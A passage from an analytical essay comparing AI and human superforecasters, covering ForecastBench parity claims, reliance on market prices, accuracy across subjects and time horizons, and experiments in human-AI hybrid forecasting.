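| Dataset questions | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI level in May 2026 |
| Market questions | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | Cassi ranked higher from 29 June 2026 |
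| Overall | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | Several systems statistically level in July 2026 |

The three projected dates were within about four months of each other, though being "statistically level" is an easier standard to meet than having two trend lines cross. The overall date was later than the other two, probably because a good overall score requires one system to do well on both kinds of question, and different models led on each. OpenAI's o3 did best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 did best on market questions.

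The market projection was partly right by accident, because GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. The trend was therefore weak evidence of how quickly models were getting better at forecasting events on their own.

The institute's later projection was worse. In March 2026, its trend line put overall parity in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028. Four months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. July 2026 is inside the interval, but a two-year interval is not much help for planning. Kučinskas and colleagues had warned that the line rested on a few record-setting models and that progress might not stay linear.

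Survey respondents expected an even later date. In February 2026 the institute published Wave 5 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. The median forecast for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

The institute's summary described superforecasters as "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that description because many of those who expected an early AI win thought it wouldn't mean much. They said the benchmark had many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data, and that its human baseline was frozen in 2024.

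One respondent said that with enough AI systems competing, one would eventually beat the superforecasters by chance. This is a serious problem for any claim that a system is the "first" to beat them. Suppose ten systems are each one standard error worse than the superforecasters. If their luck were independent, at least one would appear to be ahead 82% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because the systems answer the same questions and so partly share their luck.

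Another superforecaster disagreed and called the benchmark a high bar, because the last improvements in calibration and restraint would be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment is right that forecasters can predict an early date without thinking highly of the test. But superforecasters who thought the test favoured AI still gave a median date of 2028, and Cassi was level by mid-2026.

### The effect of showing the price

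Superforecasters used the market prices they saw, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". The published index doesn't separate good judgment from trust in the market.

Dominus proposes a "copier line", the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. In August 2026 there were two copier lines, because the price in the prompt is ten days older than the price on the day forecasts are due.

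| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Benchmark's own models, typical score with the price | 68.1 |
| Benchmark's own models, typical score without it | 51.5 |

When the typical model isn't shown the market price, it does little better than someone who always answers 50%. Seeing the price improves its performance by more than 16 points, but it would do even better by copying the price.

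Using a stricter test, Dominus found that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market and 442 did significantly worse. The test included only forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions and corrected for the luck expected across so many comparisons.

Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the test used adjusted scores, which are based on the price on the due date. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one, so the test was somewhat harder than the description implies. In a simpler count, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than copying the older price. But the institute considers the newer price the right standard for systems that can search the web, because they could look it up.

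Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to use the uncorrected values because other people had singled out both before the test. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were always the human comparison group, but it is weaker for Cassi. The institute had named Cassi because it already led the leaderboard on market questions, so its score probably includes some luck.

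Vaticinus Research (2026), which develops its own forecasting systems, used a different method to measure what models add to the market price. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, it fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then checked how much adding an AI's forecasts improved the predictions. Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the average gain in log score was about 0.001, which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to 60.06%.

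Newer models did not show a larger gain than older ones. The superforecasters' gain was about 0.09, equivalent to raising 60% to around 66%, but that figure comes from one round, with 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions. The AI figure mostly covers standard models run as part of the benchmark. Outside systems that do their own research had a modestly higher gain, though Vaticinus calls that result fragile.

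These results are consistent if plain models mostly reproduce the market's forecast while a few specialised systems improve on it. The timing of the improvement also supports this explanation. In April the best AI on market questions scored 75.8, about half a point below the due-date copier line at the time. In August Cassi was more than four points above the line.

We don't know when AI would overtake superforecasters on market questions if neither could see a price, because the superforecasters never answered the questions without one. The score of 51.5 for plain models suggests that AI without search tools would do very badly. On questions that no market covers, AI could therefore overtake superforecasters much later than on dataset questions, even though the two crossovers on ForecastBench came close together.

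### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's main objection is that AI systems improve every few months but are compared with a human score from July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its extrapolation from that date becomes less reliable over time. The objection is stronger for dataset questions, where the comparison depends on a chain of models, than for market questions, where the market price is a common standard. But even for market questions, the comparison assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026.

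Besides the lack of teamwork, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters had too little time and that too few of them answered each question. The study averaged about eight per question. The company says that even for its most basic client projects, it uses at least 16, assigns people to challenge the forecast, and updates it as news arrives. These practices would probably improve the human score, but the company doesn't estimate by how much. Cassi and the superforecasters are almost level, so even a small improvement could put the humans back in front.

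In April, Good Judgment raised two further objections based on the scores at the time. Four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment called this "noise in a small sample". It also noted that the preliminary board leaves out market questions, where superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8. The equivalent Brier scores were about 0.039 and 0.059, making the AI's roughly 50% worse.

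Both objections were reasonable in April but weaker by July. The institute's analysis of how rankings change suggests that early results on the preliminary board are fairly reliable. Many more submissions had also passed the superforecasters by then, and Cassi had closed the gap on market questions.

It would be a mistake, however, to compare the April and August scores directly. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 without their making a single new forecast. ForecastBench converts an adjusted score to the index by first adding the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, *C*:

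index = (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*)) × 100

The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, while *C* rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. In August *C* was 0.0769, which gives the superforecasters an index of 75.6. Only scores from the same day are comparable, and in same-day comparisons AI went from 4.5 points behind the superforecasters to one point ahead.

Good Judgment's July reply to the parity claim, *Not So Fast*, criticised the institute for not mentioning the copying problem that the institute itself had documented the previous autumn. It cited a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in which an AI system matched the market, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate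 was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but one success is weak evidence, since an event with a 92% chance usually happens too. The test was also a backtest, which means it was run on past decisions.

Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's Pros had beaten bots in every contest "by a large margin". By the spring 2026 contest, the margin had almost disappeared.

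The benchmark also leaves out much of what clients pay for. Most of Good Judgment's clients want a probability for each of several outcomes or a range of values, not a yes-or-no forecast. Client work also involves deciding what to ask, and in the company's trials, AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed that data existed when it didn't. These omissions limit what the benchmark can show, but they don't count against its result on the questions it includes. Good Judgment says no AI has matched its superforecasters in its client work, though it acknowledges that the sample is small.

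The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. It had published no results by early December. In November, Alexander was still citing the July announcement as evidence that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions.

Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing competition in which real decision-makers choose the topics and both sides can update their forecasts. A new round in the old format would still be valuable, because current superforecasters and current AI systems could answer the same questions. If some participants on each side also answered market questions without seeing the price, the results would show how much each side's accuracy depends on seeing it.

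## Accuracy by subject and by time horizon

ForecastBench sorts its questions by source, so a question about an election can count towards the same average as one about a football match. Several studies do sort questions by subject, and AI's scores differ widely between subjects. But most of these studies put their questions only to AI, so we can't tell from them where AI has overtaken humans.

Suppose an AI has a Brier score of 0.13 on weather questions and 0.20 on sport. If human forecasters score 0.10 on weather and 0.21 on sport, the AI is behind humans on weather and ahead on sport, even though its own score is better on weather. Its scores depend on how predictable each subject is as well as on its skill.

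### Nine categories on Polymarket

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The models saw only the question, without news or a market price. On the half of the questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of Yes answers as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216.

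The table covers the categories with at least 30 questions. The margins of error are rough and assume that scores vary as much within each category as they do overall.

| Category | Questions | Range of scores, four Claude models | Margin of error for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123–0.166 | ±0.04 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102–0.229 | ±0.07 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159–0.190 | ±0.04 |
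| Crypto | 178 | 0.164–0.176 | ±0.03 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.165–0.219 | ±0.05 |
| Sport | 243 | 0.195–0.208 | ±0.02 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198–0.202 | ±0.01 |

The gap between weather and sport is probably not due to chance, since it is at least three times its standard error for three of the four models. But it may not reflect a difference in skill. If 15% of the weather questions resolved Yes, someone who answered 15% to all of them would score about 0.128, roughly the same as the models. Li and colleagues compare the models with a constant forecast only across all the questions together, so their comparison can't rule this out for a single category.

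The models also tended to do badly on the same questions. Between pairs of Claude models, the squared errors on newer questions had an average correlation of 0.75. Some of this comes from similar training, but we would also expect it if the scores mostly reflected how hard each question was.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 geopolitics questions, so question difficulty can't explain the range. About five confident mistakes by the newer model would be enough to produce that gap, which makes it weak evidence about geopolitics in general.

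Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data could have included some of the answers, because its cutoff is January 2026 and about two fifths of the newer questions it answered had resolved by then. It scored no better than the older Sonnet 4.5, so any leaked answers seem to have helped little.

### What models remember and what they read

Some of the difference between subjects comes from the models. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four leading models' recall of 1,300 past Polymarket questions in nine subjects. The models recalled elections and economics best. For each question, the researchers then measured how well each model recalled the ten most similar past ones. They compared different models on the same question, so the question's difficulty couldn't explain differences between the models.

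Forecast error rose most with false memories of similar questions. A model's squared error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten similar questions it remembered wrongly rather than partly correctly. The increase was only a third as large for each question it didn't remember at all. However, the resolved questions seem to date from 2023 and 2024, so a model with good recall may have already known more of the answers. On open questions, models with good recall made forecasts closer to the market price, which is weaker evidence of accuracy.

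Giving models news can change which subjects they forecast well. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) asked four models 25 questions in each of six subjects, with and without up to ten news snippets. The questions postdated the models' training, and the researchers removed articles that had slipped past their date filter. Without news, the models were right on 84–88% of the geopolitics questions but 40–56% of the finance questions. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in finance from 40% to 68%, but cut DeepSeek-R1's in entertainment from 68% to 40%. One model had correctly predicted when an academic programme called MATS would open applications, but changed its answer after reading about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same acronym.

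Each of those two swings amounts to seven questions. The study had no human forecasters, and its Brier scores are unreliable. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but has a Brier score of 0.40 there. If its probabilities had matched its answers, above 50% for Yes and below 50% for No, its score could not have been worse than 0.34. The model probably reported its confidence in its answer, and the researchers read that as the probability of Yes even when the answer was No.

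Knowing which subjects a model forecasts best without news is therefore little help in predicting which ones a bot that can search will forecast best. In August 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, de Neufville thought they were close. This is one forecaster's judgement, but it counts against the idea that AI will lag on politics for many years.

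### Mergers

After one company agrees to buy another, investors bet on whether the deal will close, so AI forecasts of mergers can be compared with the market's. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 404 large deals from 42 countries, announced between February and December 2025. Twelve AI agents gathered company filings and other documents, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on 1,244 earlier deals turned the agents' findings into probabilities.

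| Forecaster | Weighted Brier score | Failure to separate good deals from bad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on past deals | 0.151 | 0.112 |
| Conventional statistical model | 0.186 | 0.153 |
| Market price, recalibrated | 0.199 | 0.183 |
| Five language models without the training | 0.201–0.259 | 0.101–0.111 |

Lower is better in both columns. The researchers weighted the Brier score so that good and bad outcomes for the target's shareholders each counted for half, though only about one deal in seven ended badly. Half of the score therefore depends on fewer than 60 deals.

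The weighting also rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk of failure. About 86% of deals turn out well, but on a typical deal a forecast of 50% has the best expected score. The researchers trained their model on extra copies of failed deals, and without them its score worsened to 0.170.

The last column avoids this problem because it is not affected by whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low overall. Even the models without special training did much better than the market by this measure. The training mainly taught GPT-4o how to turn what it had found into a probability.

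The market's forecast in this study is an estimate. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share and the shares trade at $47. That price implies an 85% chance of success if the shares would fall to $30 without the deal, but only 70% if they would fall to $40. Jajal and colleagues estimated the no-deal price from trading before the announcement, so their estimate may account for some of the market's apparent error.

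Leakage is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers used only models whose training ended before the test period and gave them dated documents instead of open web search. The study shows AI beating a market price, but it had no panel of merger specialists, so it can't show whether AI also beats the best analysts.

The merger result supports domain-by-domain overtaking, because specialised training improved accuracy more than switching to a newer general model. Before that training, GPT-4o scored 0.201 (lower is better), compared with 0.214 for the newer GPT-5.1. After training on only half of the past deals, GPT-4o scored 0.177. By contrast, the general system in *AIA Forecaster* was slightly less accurate than market prices. AI could therefore overtake human forecasters earlier in subjects where someone had a reason to collect the training data.

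### Picking start-ups

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had humans and AI models rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. Both worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The projects were still raising money, and the researchers registered the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so no model could have seen the answers.

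About 20 models compared every pair of projects twice. A crowd of 346 managers recruited online split the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked the whole list. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
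| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |

The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and that comparison favors AI because the best model was chosen after the event from about 20, while the best investor was chosen from only three. But several other models also scored above 0.60, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky model. In a second round, with 26 projects and no human participants, the models did slightly worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

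The managers were a weak human benchmark. Each compared only three pairs, so their combined ranking was based on about two judgements per pair, which left little chance for errors to cancel out. None of the humans were proven forecasters, and real investors would normally meet the founders and ask questions.

The managers did surprisingly well at picking winners. Their top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. Eleven models scored above 83%, so AI had no clear lead over the crowd on this measure. The results depend heavily on who picked one project that raised about two fifths of the top five's total, but a venture investor might still care more about this measure than about the full ranking.

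Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking alone. This suggests the task is past the cyborg period, at least for simple averaging, although 30 projects are too few to be sure.

### Results of scientific experiments

AI and human experts were about equally accurate at predicting the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions based on studies published after March 2025. Models got 14–26% right and experts about 20%. Some of the newest models may have trained on papers from shortly after that date, which would inflate their scores.

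The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on results they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the result. A lab could therefore gain a lot by trusting its scientists on the questions they consider predictable, even if a model had slightly better average accuracy.

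Specialised systems have done better against experts. The survey *AI4Research* (2025) describes one that beat experts at predicting neuroscience results and another that beat 25 experts at predicting the results of AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the paper on the second system, acknowledges that the system may rely on irrelevant features of the ideas it judges. Like the merger study, these results suggest that when AI overtakes human forecasters in a subject depends partly on whether someone builds a system for it.

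Researchers can repeat an experiment, but not an election, to see how much of the result is chance. *TasteVal* (2026) did this for AI research by running 24 experiments nine times each. Predicting that the next experiment would match the best score so far gave an average error of 0.561, in units of the usual change between experiments. Chance alone accounted for at least 0.211 of that, so even a perfect forecaster could remove at most about 62% of the error. With a similar figure for every subject, we could tell how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

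### Conditional and causal questions

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. A conditional question is about the chance of one event given another, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Tournaments rarely include these questions, partly because many can never be scored, as this one couldn't be if the Democrats lost.

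According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026 the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They expected gradual improvement, and a new benchmark was some months away. AI could therefore have caught up with humans on ordinary questions about a subject while trailing on conditional ones.

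Causal questions are harder still. Voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already weak, in which case a crash would be more likely after a Democratic win even if the win didn't cause it. One way to separate causation from correlation would be to make a forecast for every combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

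We can't directly check a causal forecast about the real world because we see only one version of events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by testing 24 models on computer simulations. They paused a simulated world, described it to the models and asked about its future. They then replayed it 1,000 times to estimate each event's true probability, and scored each yes-or-no forecast only on its avoidable error, the squared difference between the forecast and that probability.

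In FreeCiv, a strategy game with five computer-controlled civilisations, the models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the future and forecast again. When the fact should have moved their forecast by more than five points, they moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

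Most of the error came from the original forecasts. After learning the fact, the models scored 0.119 on average, while someone who knew the true starting probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. The models were bad at forecasting this game in general, so the test is weak evidence about whether they are especially bad at conditional questions.

The models did better on a causal question about vaccines. They had to predict infections in a simulated epidemic if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine. All 23 models with complete answers beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. When no one was vaccinated, though, only seven of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations applied to the same information.

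The researchers used the lowest available reasoning settings, so these results probably understate what the models could do. They also did not test humans. A contest between superforecasters and bots in the same simulated worlds would be the most direct test of whether AI has overtaken humans at causal forecasting.

### Longer time horizons

The models in these simulations also got worse at predicting quantities further ahead. In a city-building game, their average error rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. In FreeCiv, their average error more than doubled between the shortest and longest horizons. These scores leave out the randomness of the simulation, so the errors didn't grow just because the distant future is less certain. But the models saw only a summary of each world, and the missing details may matter more over time.

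Models also set their upper estimates too low on real data. Lee and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962. Each forecast included a number that cases should exceed only a quarter of the time, but when models forecast 20 weeks ahead, cases exceeded it 82% of the time. Upper estimates this low would give far too little warning of a large epidemic.

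Human forecasters also become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, and we don't know whether their accuracy falls faster than AI's. The tournaments mostly cover events within a few months. Questions about the 2040s have no outcomes yet, so no one can show that AI has overtaken humans on them. Human accuracy on such questions is uncertain too. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

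### Forecasting AI progress

Superforecasters have a poor recent record on AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

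| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
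| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows that knowing the field did not guarantee accurate forecasts. The median date given by the more than 1,000 surveyed researchers, who had all published at leading AI conferences, was 28 years too late. Todd, who writes about AI and was more optimistic than most forecasters, gave the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

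These misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than separate mistakes would be. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, the highest forecasts looked best on almost every measure. If progress had slowed instead, the superforecasters might have looked best. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

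Alexander notes that AI forecasters underestimated AI progress too, so there is no sign that they have overtaken humans on this subject. The humans they need to beat here are probably AI specialists rather than superforecasters.

The specialists' advantage may not extend to the politics of AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a scenario for 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected that chatbots would become assistants and agents and that training runs would cost more than $100 million. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and neither happened to the extent he predicted. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario, Kokotajlo and others had China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, but the companies were still competing then.

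Nardo's explanation is that specialists predicted AI's abilities by extending steady trends on a graph, which doesn't work for questions such as how voters will respond to job losses. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of claims from two scenarios, mostly without probabilities, and Nardo doesn't compare the specialists with superforecasters on the same political questions. If Nardo is right, then even within this one subject, AI may have to beat specialists at predicting what AI will be able to do and superforecasters at predicting how governments will react.

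## Experiments on people forecasting with AI

To test whether forecasting is in a cyborg period, researchers need to score people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same questions. Many experiments lack at least one of these scores.

How the person and the AI work together also matters. The person can look at the AI's forecast and decide how far to follow it, or the two can forecast separately and have their answers combined by a formula. Someone who edits the AI's forecast can use knowledge that the AI lacks, but may trust it at the wrong times. A formula with fixed weights avoids that mistake, but it can't give the person more weight on a question where they have special knowledge.

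### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, compared human-machine forecasting with human-only forecasting before modern language models existed. Its summary, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, reports that the programme ended in May 2020 after nearly three years, with a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline.

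*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems. Over eight months of 2019, 547 people recruited online used SAGE to forecast 398 questions on topics such as oil prices, flu cases and battle deaths. Some saw only historical data, while others also saw forecasts from statistical models, which mostly extended past trends. A control group of 538 people had neither. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts by formula. The combined forecasts scored 0.3065 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The best method that used only the control group's forecasts scored 0.3398.

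Adding machine forecasts to the formula produced very little of this gain. The winning version of SAGE also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that SAGE's way of combining human forecasts would have produced 31% of the gain with the control group alone. Adding SAGE's own forecasters raised this to 97%, and the machine forecasts accounted for the remaining 3%.

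Seeing the models' forecasts may also have improved people's own forecasts. On questions that the strongest model covered, the combined forecast of people who could see model forecasts had a 6% better Brier score than that of people who couldn't. Adding the models' forecasts to the formula improved the score by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Only skilled forecasters seemed to benefit from seeing the models' forecasts, and the average person who saw them did no better than the control group.

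The models alone were slightly less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts, so SAGE's small gains fit the start of a cyborg period. The models helped more when there were fewer human forecasts. When the researchers randomly deleted some of them, to imitate a crowd spread over more questions, accuracy fell less if the formula included the models.

### Forecasting with a chatbot

By late 2023, AI could discuss a question with a forecaster instead of just extending a trend line. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people recruited online each forecast six numbers, such as the number of refugees and migrants crossing the Mediterranean in December and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. The table shows the average error, in units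 of the control group's spread on each question.

| Assistant | Average error | Error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to follow superforecasters' methods | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to be overconfident and neglect base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Control: an older model, told not to forecast | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The good assistant cut forecasters' errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, even though the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its forecast for the Mediterranean crossings was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

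Much of the surprise comes from one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, a far smaller number. Users of the overconfident assistant gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher than the other groups did, and came closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. But the researchers decided to leave it out only after seeing the results. They also departed from their plan by trimming extreme answers in all three groups rather than only in the control group.

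The overconfident assistant helped even when the bitcoin question was excluded. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through the numbers made people think harder, whatever the quality of the advice. The experiment can't confirm this, because the control group's chatbot was weaker and was also barred from forecasting.

The experiment shows that a strong chatbot willing to forecast helps ordinary people more than a weak one that isn't. It can't show that forecasting was in a cyborg period, because it had no group working without AI and didn't test whether people with GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4 Turbo alone. The researchers compare the result to chess and expect the benefit of human involvement to disappear if AI becomes better than people at most of the skills forecasting requires.

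### When the AI is the stronger partner

Outside forecasting, many more experiments have scored humans alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

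The average hides a reversal. When humans were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
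| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because the researchers pick the better member by its score, which may include luck. But this affects both kinds of experiment, so it can't explain the reversal.

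If forecasting follows the same pattern, the cyborg period for people who edit AI forecasts will end at about the crossover. The medical diagnoses that Campagner and colleagues checked also suggested this. A good formula for combining human and AI forecasts could make use of the human ones for longer. This is uncertain because the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and in most of them people chose from a fixed set of answers rather than giving probabilities.

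Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small pilot that did have all three scores for forecasting. Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three but forecast individually. Each team answered ten live Polymarket questions, and some teams could use one of four language models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

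Afterwards, Ming grouped the people with AI by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the AI's answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, reasoning about what it might have missed.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
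| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Everyone with AI | 42 | 0.136 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |

As a group, people with AI did only slightly better than people without it, and much worse than the AI alone. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in cases where AI alone does better than people alone. Even the Automators scored well below the AI, so they can't simply have copied the forecasts it made on its own.

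The Cyborgs' success is much weaker evidence. There were only nine of them, and their lead over the average model could be luck (p = 0.06). Teammates answered the same questions, so several Cyborgs may have benefited from one easy set. Someone who copied the Polymarket price would also have scored about 0.035, and Ming doesn't describe any safeguard against this. The Validators' score is strange too, because always answering 50% would have earned 0.25.

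Cyborgs scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to see other people's perspectives. Ming tested a chatbot that asked questions but gave no answers on a separate pool of 30 people. The share of Cyborgs rose from 21% to 30%, a difference of two or three people, and users rated the chatbot 1 or 2 out of 10.

### Combining separate forecasts

Combining human and AI answers with a formula prevents the AI from swaying people, but the combined answers can still be worse than the AI's own if the formula gives people too much say. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule for yes-or-no decisions. One human and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human decides.

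This rule overturns the AI's answer only when both humans disagree with it. It therefore beats the AI only if two humans who agree are more reliable than the AI. If each human is right with probability *p* and their errors are unrelated, two who agree are right with probability:

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

If the humans are right 70% of the time, an AI that is right more than 84% of the time does better alone. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers this threshold.

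The researchers applied the rule to six existing data sets. The two about forecasting came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and the public's answers on ForecastBench. In all six, the rule beat a majority vote of three humans and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions, but it did worse than the AI alone. It would suit an organisation that must have a person approve every decision, but not one that only wants accuracy.

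Weights estimated from past results can do better. *AIA Forecaster*, the report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, tests this with market prices in place of individual human forecasts. In Bridgewater's system, several AI agents research a question separately. A supervisor agent looks for points where they disagree and searches for evidence to settle those points. A final step moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%.

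The researchers then found the mix of AI forecast and market price with the lowest Brier score.

| Questions | AI | Market price | Combination | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On heavily traded markets, combining the AI's forecast with the market price was more accurate than using either alone, and cut the market's squared error by about 4%. Applying the Bates-Granger formula to these results gives a correlation of about 0.8 between the AI's errors and the market's. If that correlation held as AI improved, adding the market price to the AI's forecast would keep improving accuracy until the market's errors were about 1.2 times as large as the AI's.

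On ForecastBench, adding the market price to the AI's forecast made the forecast slightly less accurate. This is weak evidence that people had nothing to add, because the AI had already seen the price and could take it into account. The result also rests on only 76 questions.

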